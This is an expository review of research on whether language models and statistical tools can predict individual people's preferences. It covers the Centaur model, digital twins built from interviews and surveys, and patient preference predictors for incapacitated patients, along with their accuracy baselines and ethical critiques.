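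Binz and colleagues had reported better simulations of a game that tests how people explore two options. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and both explored a similar amount. Namazova and colleagues simulated the same game and found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't change its behaviour when it had more turns left. Average scores can be similar despite such a difference, so researchers need to check the specific pattern an experiment was designed to reveal.

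In other tests, Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could perform well outside normal human limits, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* on the website Kritik Bakis. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and the researchers could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond.

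### Prediction without a theory

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur would explain little even if it behaved exactly like a person, because predicting behavior does not explain it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) adds that other language models can fit people's choices in one well-known learning task about as well as Centaur. These models were not trained on the task and only looked up information about its structure. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model works the way a mind does.

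A machine that only has to predict choices might not need to work like a mind. The lack of a theory is a bigger problem when the machine has to act on people's behalf. Centaur learns to predict whatever people do, including their mistakes. A model like it might correctly predict that Shah and colleagues' student will finish her paper late, but an assistant could not infer from this whether she wants to finish it late. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that more behavioural data alone would not settle that question.

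The team that built Centaur did not respond to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings. The closest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), which three members of that team co-wrote. It accepts that Centaur differs from people in some respects, but argues that the model can still help researchers find theories.

Their system used AI agents to invent theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings, some more reliable than others. Over 25 rounds, the agents designed experiments, ran them on Centaur instead of people, and revised whichever theory did worse. The researchers then tested how well the final theories predicted the share of real people who chose each product in ten experiments.

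The better of the two final theories had a typical error of about 14 percentage points. A classic rule that relies on the most reliable rating that differs between the products had an error of about 33 points, and one that counts how many ratings favour each product had an error of about 40. Theories that the system had developed with human participants had errors of about 13 points, but they had an advantage because they came from the same ten experiments.

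The winning theory is also easy to understand. Under it, people consider the most reliable ratings first and may stop if one product is far enough ahead on one of them. Otherwise they weigh all the ratings together. The theory gives researchers a decision model they can inspect and argue about, which Centaur's own predictions do not.

Jagadish and colleagues had chosen a favourable case. The task closely resembled one in Centaur's training data, and participants never learned whether a choice was right, so Centaur could not use feedback as a shortcut. Each choice was also independent of the last, so the task avoided the sequences in which Namazova and colleagues had found problems. The researchers recommend switching to human participants when an experiment moves far from the training data. This advice is hard to follow for preferences about things that have never happened, because no experiment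 can put people in those situations, and asking people to imagine them may create the preference the model was supposed to predict.

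## Predicting one particular person

A language model that predicts the majority's choice for every person will be wrong about everyone in the minority. In the study of life stories, a few facts about each person did little to improve GPT-5.4's predictions of their choices. Other researchers have given models far more information about each person, such as a two-hour interview or hundreds of survey answers. They call the result a digital twin, which is a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would.

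### Building a twin

The data usually come from interviews, surveys or existing records. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each. Following a script by sociologists, it asked people for their life stories and their views on current issues, and it added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts average about 6,500 words.

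*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 Americans. Over four sessions, they answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and other topics. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that began in 1984 and returns to the same people for years.

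The simplest way to use such a record is to put all of it in the prompt, followed by a new question. Some researchers summarise it first, which saves money but loses detail. For example, one woman in the German panel chose the lowest of six options when asked whether she gets annoyed if others take her attention away, but the summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed. Using the raw answers instead of a summary raised accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points for two of Kinzinger and Hartmann's three models and by less than one point for the third, but made the prompt nearly three times as long.

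The alternative is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts recorded answers better. A fine-tuned model can learn from many people which answers tend to go together, but it still needs some data about a particular person to tell that person apart from everybody else.

### The ceiling and the baseline

Researchers usually compare a twin's accuracy with the self-consistency ceiling, the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The study of life stories showed that this ceiling is only a rough limit, but without it researchers would count unpredictable changes of mind against the twin.

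The item-mean baseline is the score from predicting the average answer to each question for everybody, or the most common answer if the question has separate categories. Suppose 75% of people say yes to a question and people repeat their own answer 85% of the time. A program that always predicts yes will be right 75% of the time, which is 88% of the ceiling, even though it contains no information about any individual.

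A fairer measure is how much of the distance between the baseline and the ceiling a twin covers:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The program that always predicts yes scores zero. A twin that is right 80% of the time scores 50%, even though its accuracy is 94% of the ceiling.

Researchers can also calculate, for each question, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's. The correlation is high only if the twins of people who gave high answers also give high answers, so a program that predicts the same answer for everybody gets no credit.

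*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 studies that used language models' predictions of human answers. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported an item-mean baseline.

### An early success

The best-known result comes from the first version of Park and colleagues' study, in 2024. Twins built with GPT-4o gave the same answer as their human counterparts to 68.85% of 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, so the twins were said to be 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.71.

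The figure varies between versions of the study. Kinzinger and Hartmann quote a later version that gives 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 for interviews combined with survey answers and 0.74 for demographics. All of these ratios make the twins look better than they are, because a method that uses no personal data also scores high. In the 2026 version, always predicting the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of the 79.5% ceiling.

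The interviews improved on demographic facts by a clear margin. But a reader who saw only the 85% figure could easily have concluded that the twins had captured most of what made each person different.

### The Columbia tests

The first tests of Twin-2K-500 were also encouraging, with a reported accuracy of 72%, which was 88% of the ceiling. But these tests used well-known surveys and experiments, which the language model might have seen during training. Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same participants to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 measures, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

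They scored each prediction by its distance from the person's answer:

accuracy = 1 − (average difference / range of the scale)

If someone picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

| What GPT-4.1 had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey history | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
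| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full history of more than 500 answers was no more accurate than 14 demographic facts, as the difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. It did improve the correlation, but a correlation of about 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. (The correlation is above zero even with no personal data because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

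Correlation can rise without accuracy improving, because twins may rank people correctly but get their levels wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from full histories might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the twins built from full histories show which person feels less in control.

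Other settings made little difference. The best version of GPT-4.1 reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232, and newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. Twins built on Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways the twins misrepresented people. One is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from its human counterpart's, but by only 0.175 from the answer the same model gave with no personal data.

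Another problem is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of twins given only demographic facts. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because people's answers contain noise that no twin could match, whereas two versions of the same model tend to answer in similar ways. But the result fits the finding that the full histories added almost nothing to accuracy.

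Twins are less accurate for some groups than others, a problem called representation bias. They did worst for people with less education and lower incomes, and for those whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. An assistant built this way would therefore give worse service to some of the people with the least power to complain.

The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, they expressed more trust in other people, more support for paying taxes to improve healthcare, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and less worry about the effect of targeted advertising on privacy.

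The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to get perfect scores on factual questions that many participants got wrong, and they more often chose the answer a careful reasoner would give. In a famous experiment, they strongly reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default option, probably because the model had learned the published result. They did not reproduce this tendency in a newly designed experiment. Famous experiments may therefore be a poor test of how well a twin predicts preferences that nobody has studied.

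### Why richer data help so little

Ahn and colleagues published a likely explanation in August 2026. They divide each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + question-specific signal + noise

The item mean is the average answer to a question. The person signal is a person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The question-specific signal is whatever else is stable about how this person answers this question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but cilantro less. Noise is the part that changes when the person answers the same question again.

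Twin-2K-500 asked people some questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much each part contributes to the differences between people.

| Part of the difference from the average answer | Share of the variation | How much of it the twins recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | About a third |
| Question-specific signal | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | None, because it is unpredictable |

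Most of the variation between people's answers is therefore stable but specific to the question. A description of someone's personality and background helps mainly to predict the small part that is general across questions. It helps with the rest only if it contains something related to the question. The twins did much better on ten questions about support for government policies than on the others, where they recovered almost none of the question-specific signal.

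The twins also did worse than the item-mean baseline in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Twin-2K-500, the baseline reached 92.6% of the self-consistency ceiling and the twins 89.0%. Even if twins can distinguish people slightly, they can still do worse than the baseline because they also have to predict the average answer, which the baseline takes from real people. In the Columbia studies, the twins' average answers were typically off by about 9 points out of 100.

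A simple statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the same question explained 15.4% of the variation between people on Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the language model. The comparison is uneven, since the language model had not seen anyone's answers to the question. Still, it suggests that the twins failed partly because they made poor use of the information in the participants' records.

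Fine-tuning did not solve this. It made the twins' answers in the Columbia studies about as varied as people's, but the differences between twins did not match the differences between the people they modeled. It also reduced how much of the question-specific signal the twins recovered. In a collection of 210 social science experiments, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the differences between people in the experiments it had trained on, but only 0.7% in new ones, where a model without fine-tuning explained 1.8%.

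The item-mean baseline requires other people's answers to the same question. If nobody has answered the question, there is no human average to use, and a language model's estimate may be the best one available. Across the questions in the Columbia studies, the twins' average answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.77. So a model may be useful for a new question even though it does worse than the baseline on questions people have already answered, but mostly because it estimates what people in general would say.

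### From present beliefs to new situations

A machine that acts for someone has to predict how they would respond when circumstances change. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using 54 people's opinions on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, the rules about what people may build where. A chatbot interviewed each person about their reasons. Models then used the interview to predict the person's present beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more supportive of cameras. They also predicted answers about new situations, such as how the person would feel if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem.

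| | Present beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Same person, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Share of the gap closed | 62% | 38% |

Models closed much less of the gap on new situations, even though the scoring there was lenient. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. The ceilings are uncertain because they come from only 13 people, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, but the difference between the two tasks is large.

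The most common mistake was predicting that a person's opinion would not change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion would change only 49% of the time, although it was 89% accurate on the direction of the change. Longer interviews slightly improved predictions of present beliefs but hardly improved predictions about new situations.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with mismatched interviews. Given the person's own interview on the right topic, the model predicted 63.1% of their answers about new situations. Given another person's interview on the same topic, it predicted only 39.3%, so it had been using information about the individual. Given the right person's interview on a different topic, it predicted 44.6%, about the same as random guessing, so someone's views on surveillance cameras barely helped the model predict their views on zoning.

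This is a serious problem for predicting unstated preferences, because the available evidence will often be about other topics. De Font-Reaulx's approach would be to look for a value that explains both opinions, such as a dislike of government interference. GPT-4o seems instead to have matched the question to similar statements in the interview. People's views may also be less consistent across topics than his approach requires, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from a failure of the model.

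### Panel records and social media posts

In June 2026, Kinzinger and Hartmann reported much better results from the German panel. They gave three small open models up to 766 facts and answers about each of 500 people and tested them on 183 other questions. One of the models, Qwen 3, was 65% to 66% accurate with no personal data, 70.6% with demographic facts and 76.2% with the full record. The best accuracy from any model was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times the figure from the Columbia studies.

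More data about a person helped most on questions where the typical answer was a poor guide. Giving the models the full record rather than just demographic facts raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of questions and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. Letting the models reason before answering improved the correlation for two of the three but barely changed accuracy.

These gains are real, but most of them don't concern preferences. Only 3.8% of the test questions were about attitudes, values or personality, and far more were about migration, housing, employment and income. Kinzinger and Hartmann also divided the questions at random, so a person's record often contained facts closely related to the one being tested. Someone's job and household size may reveal a lot about their income and home, but less about what they want. Ahn and colleagues point out that the study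 also didn't compare its twins with the average human answer.

Everyday writing seems to be a weaker source. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models complete a 60-question personality test as those people. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models did better for people near the middle of each personality trait than for those at the extremes, as one would expect if they were mostly predicting an average person.

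GPT-4 did much better when Di Cursi and colleagues gave it a person's personality scores directly, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So it could turn a description of someone into suitable answers, but had more trouble getting that description from their posts. All four models were old by the time of the study, and newer ones might infer more from the same posts.

### When twins can replace people's answers

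Researchers would like to use digital twins to survey fewer people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) define a test for this, called statistical substitutability, in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* Twins pass the test for a quantity, such as the effect of a new message on voters, if adding their predictions to a smaller human sample gives an estimate at least as precise as the full sample would, without introducing bias.

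The method uses people for whom there is both a real answer and a twin's prediction. Their answers show how far the twins are off on average, and the researchers correct for that. Whether the predictions also make the estimate more precise depends on the correlation *ρ* between the twins' answers and people's, after subtracting the average for each group in the experiment. With an unlimited supply of predictions:

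largest possible reduction in variance = *ρ*²

The squared correlation, *ρ*², must be larger than the missing share of the human sample to make up for it. A study that is 10% short of participants therefore needs a correlation above √0.1, or about 0.32.

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation *ρ* for 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500. The median was 0.028, at which the twins could replace less than one participant in a thousand. The highest was 0.260, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, so the twins could not have made up for a 10% shortfall in participants in any of the experiments.

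Twins can fail this test while appearing to reproduce an experiment well. One of the 12 experiments tested whether describing the same outcomes differently changes people's choices. The effect was fairly close in people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94). But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins were almost no help in predicting which people would choose differently from the rest of their group. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

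A more favourable test used questions about how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where a person's own party is obviously relevant. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of six models, at 0.222, but no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9%. More detailed descriptions of people helped some models and made others worse.

Statistical substitutability is a standard for research on groups, where errors about individuals can partly cancel out. This does not happen when a machine acts for one person. If its twin of that person contains almost no information about how they differ from others, adding more twins will not help.

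### The case for twins

Anthis, Liu and colleagues argued in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) that most studies had used only a small fraction of the methods that could make simulations more accurate. The 2026 version of Park and colleagues' study is the best evidence for this view. It repeats the original test with Claude Opus 5.5, includes a baseline, and leaves out 27 survey questions that closely resembled those in the interview.

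| Predictor | Same answer as the person | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned, with the same data | 75.2% | 79% |
| Same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

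Better data made the largest difference. The interview raised accuracy by 9 percentage points over demographic facts, and the survey answers added about 3 more. Fine-tuning a much smaller model added 2.4. The choice of language model seems to have mattered less, because GPT-4o had already reached 68.85% with the interviews in 2024, though on a slightly different set of questions. A random fifth of each interview was enough to reach 67.1%.

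Using the interview and survey answers together also improved personality predictions. On a five-point scale, the typical error was 0.47, compared with 0.65 both for predictions from demographic facts and for predicting the average score for everybody. When people retook the test, their scores typically differed from their first scores by 0.30.

Park and colleagues also checked for the distortions that the Columbia team described. Twins given only demographic facts agreed with a generic model 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. The richer data closed about half the gap between demographic twins and real people on seven of eight measures of distortion. The accuracy gap between education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points, but the gap between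 people with different levels of religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

These results differ from the failures on Twin-2K-500, but the two sets of tests measured different things. The General Social Survey covers many of the same parts of life as the interview. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The fine-tuned model had also trained on the kinds of question in the test. The Columbia studies covered new subjects, for which the records often contained nothing relevant.

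Twins can predict individuals, as their defenders say, but the critics are right that this ability does not extend far beyond the topics in the data. Park and colleagues accept much of this, noting that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting if the task concerned exercise. Three of them also have a financial interest in the subject, having co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, after they designed the study and collected the data but before they revised it. The team has not released the interviews publicly, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

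The richer data did not improve predictions in five economic games, where participants decided how much money to share with other players or trust them with. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave a typical error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twins with demographic facts had an error of 0.27, and those with interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29, compared with 0.21 when people played again. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but only by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone. Participants played for real money, so the twins did worst where people had to act on their preferences and not just describe them.

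## Predicting the treatment choices of patients who cannot speak

Hospitals often have to act on a guess about what a patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. An ambulance crew revived her, but six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

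An advance directive is a record of the treatments a person would accept if they could no longer decide. Most people never write one, and those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, typically a close relative, who should try to make the choice the patient would have made. This standard, called substituted judgement, requires the surrogate to predict a preference the patient never stated.

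### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives predict patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. Researchers had asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in hypothetical scenarios where they could no longer decide. Each patient's surrogate separately predicted the answers. The review covered 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs.

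Accuracy varied widely between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median of 71%, with half of the results between 64% and 75% and a full range of 33% to 100%.

Neither of the two most popular remedies improved surrogates' accuracy in the 2006 review. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the default next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem only to make relatives less likely to say they don't know. However, in one study of 60 patient-surrogate pairs in the dementia review, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

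Even 68% may overstate how much relatives know about the individual, because they can often be right by giving the answer most people would give. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* illustrates this with 200 pairs. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's data, shows the share of patients who gave the more popular answer.

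| Choice after a stroke | Relatives correct | Always predicting the popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a place in a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the relatives, who didn't know which answer would turn out to be popular. But the study's own measure, kappa, leads to a similar conclusion. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance if relatives and patients gave each answer as often as they did but without any link between them:

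kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of relatives chose the drug, so chance agreement is about 95.1%:

kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.18 was the highest in the study.

### Predicting from people like the patient

If relatives do little better than a popular answer, a computer could supply the popular answer instead. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a very simple rule for doing this. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. They based the rule on surveys of the American public, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults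 said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

The rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than 68% because the researchers could use only scenarios the surveys covered, which tended to be easier. They also had to decide how to apply the rule when a scenario used words like "unlikely" rather than a probability. Still, the rule did as well as people who had often known the patient for decades, even though it contained no information about any individual. Relatives presumably know things the rule leaves out, but they seem to lose that advantage by misjudging what people generally want. Digital twins had the same problem when they predicted less accurately than the item-mean baseline.

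In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a more detailed version called the Patient Preference Predictor. It would start with a representative survey of 110 to 130 questions. Most would ask about the respondents themselves, including their age, education, religion, health, fear of death and experience of medical care. The rest would ask about their general goals, such as living longer or avoiding pain, and whether they would want treatment in 10 to 20 scenarios.

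Each scenario would specify how impaired the patient is at the start, how burdensome the treatment is, what condition it might leave them in, how likely each result is and how long it would last. Naming only a disease and a treatment would be too vague, because someone might accept a month in intensive care for a good chance of recovery but refuse it for a slight one.

A statistical model would then estimate how each characteristic affects the answers. To see how this might work, take the survey finding that 25% of people would want to be kept alive in a hopeless coma, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose, with an invented figure, that strong religious belief doubles those odds:

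odds for a religious patient = (1 / 3) × 2 = 2 / 3, or a probability of 40%

The model still predicts that a religious patient would refuse. A characteristic would have to triple the odds of accepting treatment to make the two answers equally likely, so adding personal facts to the model may improve its probabilities without changing many of its predictions. The better probabilities could still be useful, because a family that knows the chance of refusal is 60% rather than 75% has more reason to look for other evidence.

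Rid and Wendler expect their predictor to beat relatives, since even the average person's preferences predict patients' choices about as well as relatives do. But they warn that relatives would have to supply facts about the patient, and that religious relatives, for example, might overestimate how religious the patient was. They also warn that people who refuse to think about death, who are the least likely to have left instructions, may refuse to take the survey.

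*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first predictor built with machine learning. Starke, Jox and colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, all aged 58 or over, to predict whether they would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. The best version was right 70.6% of the time on average.

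That is close to the usual figure for relatives, but the relatives in the 16 studies predicted answers to different questions. In a fair comparison, the relatives of the same Swiss participants would predict the same answers. The comparison would also include the score for always predicting the majority's choice.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, which would rely mainly on data about the individual. The possible sources they list include the patient's own writing (such as emails, blogs and social media posts), records of past treatment decisions, answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, choices in experiments designed to reveal trade-offs, and what relatives say about the patient.

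Developers would fine-tune a language model on this material and then ask it what the patient would want. They could give medical records more influence by training on them more times than on, say, a shopping history. They could also train the model on population data first, which would help when a patient had written little. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure they would be, and how much they would want their family involved. For S, it might predict that she would want the feeding to continue, even if most women of her age and background would not.

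The original proposal reported no test of treatment predictions, and by early 2026 the team had not completed a detailed prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues cite a study that used interviews to build simulations of 1,000 Americans as evidence that language models can predict preferences with about 85% accuracy. But the figure means that the simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again, and most of the questions were not about medicine.

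*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, May 2026) tested more directly whether GPT-4 could detect differences between kidney patients. The researchers used a statistical model of real patients' choices to simulate 605 patients, each with their own priorities. Every simulated patient made six choices between two kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 received some of these choices and predicted another.

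| Earlier choices given to GPT-4 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% |
| 5 | 80.0% |

Much of the 75.5% could come from priorities that nearly all patients share, such as wanting a kidney to last. The rise of 4.5 percentage points is better evidence that GPT-4 learned something about individuals, although each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. The simulated patients also followed the model's formula, with some random variation, and real patients' choices are unlikely to fit it so closely.

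The same team found slower learning in a study of cancer treatment, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* The study simulated 50 patients who weighed survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 predicted their choices correctly 53% of the time when given five earlier choices, 64% when given ten, and about 70% in the main tests, where it was given 28.

Language models may also fail to use personal evidence that simpler programs can use. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave several models 20 of a person's judgements about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The examples improved the models' predictions of that person's other judgements little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same examples was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could be undecided. These were moral views about other people's treatment, so the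 result may not apply to patients' choices about their own care. But it suggests that developers should compare any language model with an ordinary statistical method before choosing it.

### Learning from a patient's reasoning

A third design asks people to work through dilemmas while they can still explain their choices. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that presents scenarios and records how a person's priorities, such as a long life, comfort, independence and sparing others a burden, change with the circumstances. The system then applies these priorities to new medical situations, shows which values led to each suggestion and points out inconsistencies.

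Suppose a woman would accept dialysis three times a week if she could live at home, but would refuse it if she also needed constant nursing. Her answers don't show a general preference for or against dialysis. If she explains that she couldn't bear to depend on others, the system can infer that she might also refuse a ventilator that would leave her in a nursing home. As in Miriam's case, a record of her reasons shows what she wants from treatment.

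In a test reported in August 2026, P4-DT, an agent trained on patients' reasoning about varied dilemmas, achieved 81.7% accuracy with 12 pairs of patients and relatives. The result is promising, but 12 patients are too few to establish how accurate the method is. If each patient had answered five test questions, for example, 81.7% would mean 49 correct predictions out of 60, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 89% even if every answer were independent. Answers from the same person usually aren't independent, because a system with a wrong model of someone's priorities will tend to get several of their answers wrong, so the interval would probably be wider.

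On the same assumptions, researchers would need about 130 patients to estimate the accuracy to within 3 percentage points. Comparing 81.7% with the relatives' 68% would also be a mistake, because a different choice of scenarios was enough to raise relatives' accuracy to 78.4% in the 2007 study. The fair comparison is with the relatives in the same test, but with 12 pairs, even a large difference could depend on two or three families.

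The Singapore project reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but describes its work as a proof of concept. People can also overestimate such a system. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in four workshops to train an agent as their proxy for future care. They concluded that designers must keep users' expectations realistic and settle who is accountable for deploying the agent and for deciding when to stop using it.

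### Whether population data are the wrong kind of reason

Some philosophers object to the population-based predictor even if it is accurate. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares it to criminal sentencing. A judge should consider what might lead this particular offender to commit another crime, not how often people of the same race reoffend. Sharadin argues that a decision about resuscitation should likewise depend only on what would lead this particular patient to want or refuse it.

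The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a judge who ignores group statistics can still consider the offender's record, whereas doctors may have no other evidence about the patient. They still have to act, and continuing treatment by default is also a guess about what the patient would want. Relatives use generalisations too, as when a son reasons that nobody would want to live like that. But the objection is stronger when the statistics concern race or income, because a hospital could use them to justify withholding expensive care from groups that already receive less of it.

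A related objection is that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a husband remembers his wife saying she would refuse a feeding tube, doctors will give weight to this whether or not he understands her reasons.

*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by proposing a different use for predictors. When nobody can tell what a patient would have wanted, doctors often try to choose what is best for the patient, especially in intensive care. Weissglass and colleagues argue that predictors could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if impersonal data have no place in substituted judgement. This seems a sensible place to start, although it gives up the aim of treating patients as they would have chosen.

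Patients may also care how others predict their preferences. Someone might not mind a prediction based on medical records but object to one based on old social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor or exclude particular data. That protects people who considered the matter in advance, but the predictor is mainly for those who did not. Earp and colleagues take no position on whether to use it without prior consent.

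In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they made decisions according to the patient's best interests. Surrogates commonly thought that they, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. An accurate predictor could therefore still have little influence on treatment.

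Sharadin also worries that a system rewarded for accurate predictions has an incentive to make people easier to predict. A model cannot do this if doctors first consult it after the patient falls unconscious, but a system that discusses dilemmas with healthy people over months or years could ask questions that change the preferences it is supposed to record.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that personal data don't make preference predictors useful. If a patient's writing contains evidence about the treatment, the family and doctors should read it themselves. If it doesn't, the model will rely on patterns in other people's writing, and its answer will be a population-based prediction in the patient's style. That could be worse than an openly statistical prediction, because the family may think they are hearing the patient's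 own view.

The second half of this argument is persuasive when a model relies on ordinary emails and posts. Most people rarely write about ventilators, and Facebook posts did not consistently help language models predict even their writers' personalities. Earp and colleagues want predictions to include a confidence estimate, which would help only if the estimate were low when the model had no relevant evidence.

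For the first half, Marchegiani proposes a tool called the Patient Preference Retriever, which would search a patient's writing for passages related to the decision and quote them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Each passage would come with its date, source and context, which fine-tuning tends to lose. For example, a remark that someone would "rather die than use a wheelchair" means little if they made it as a joke to a friend at 19.

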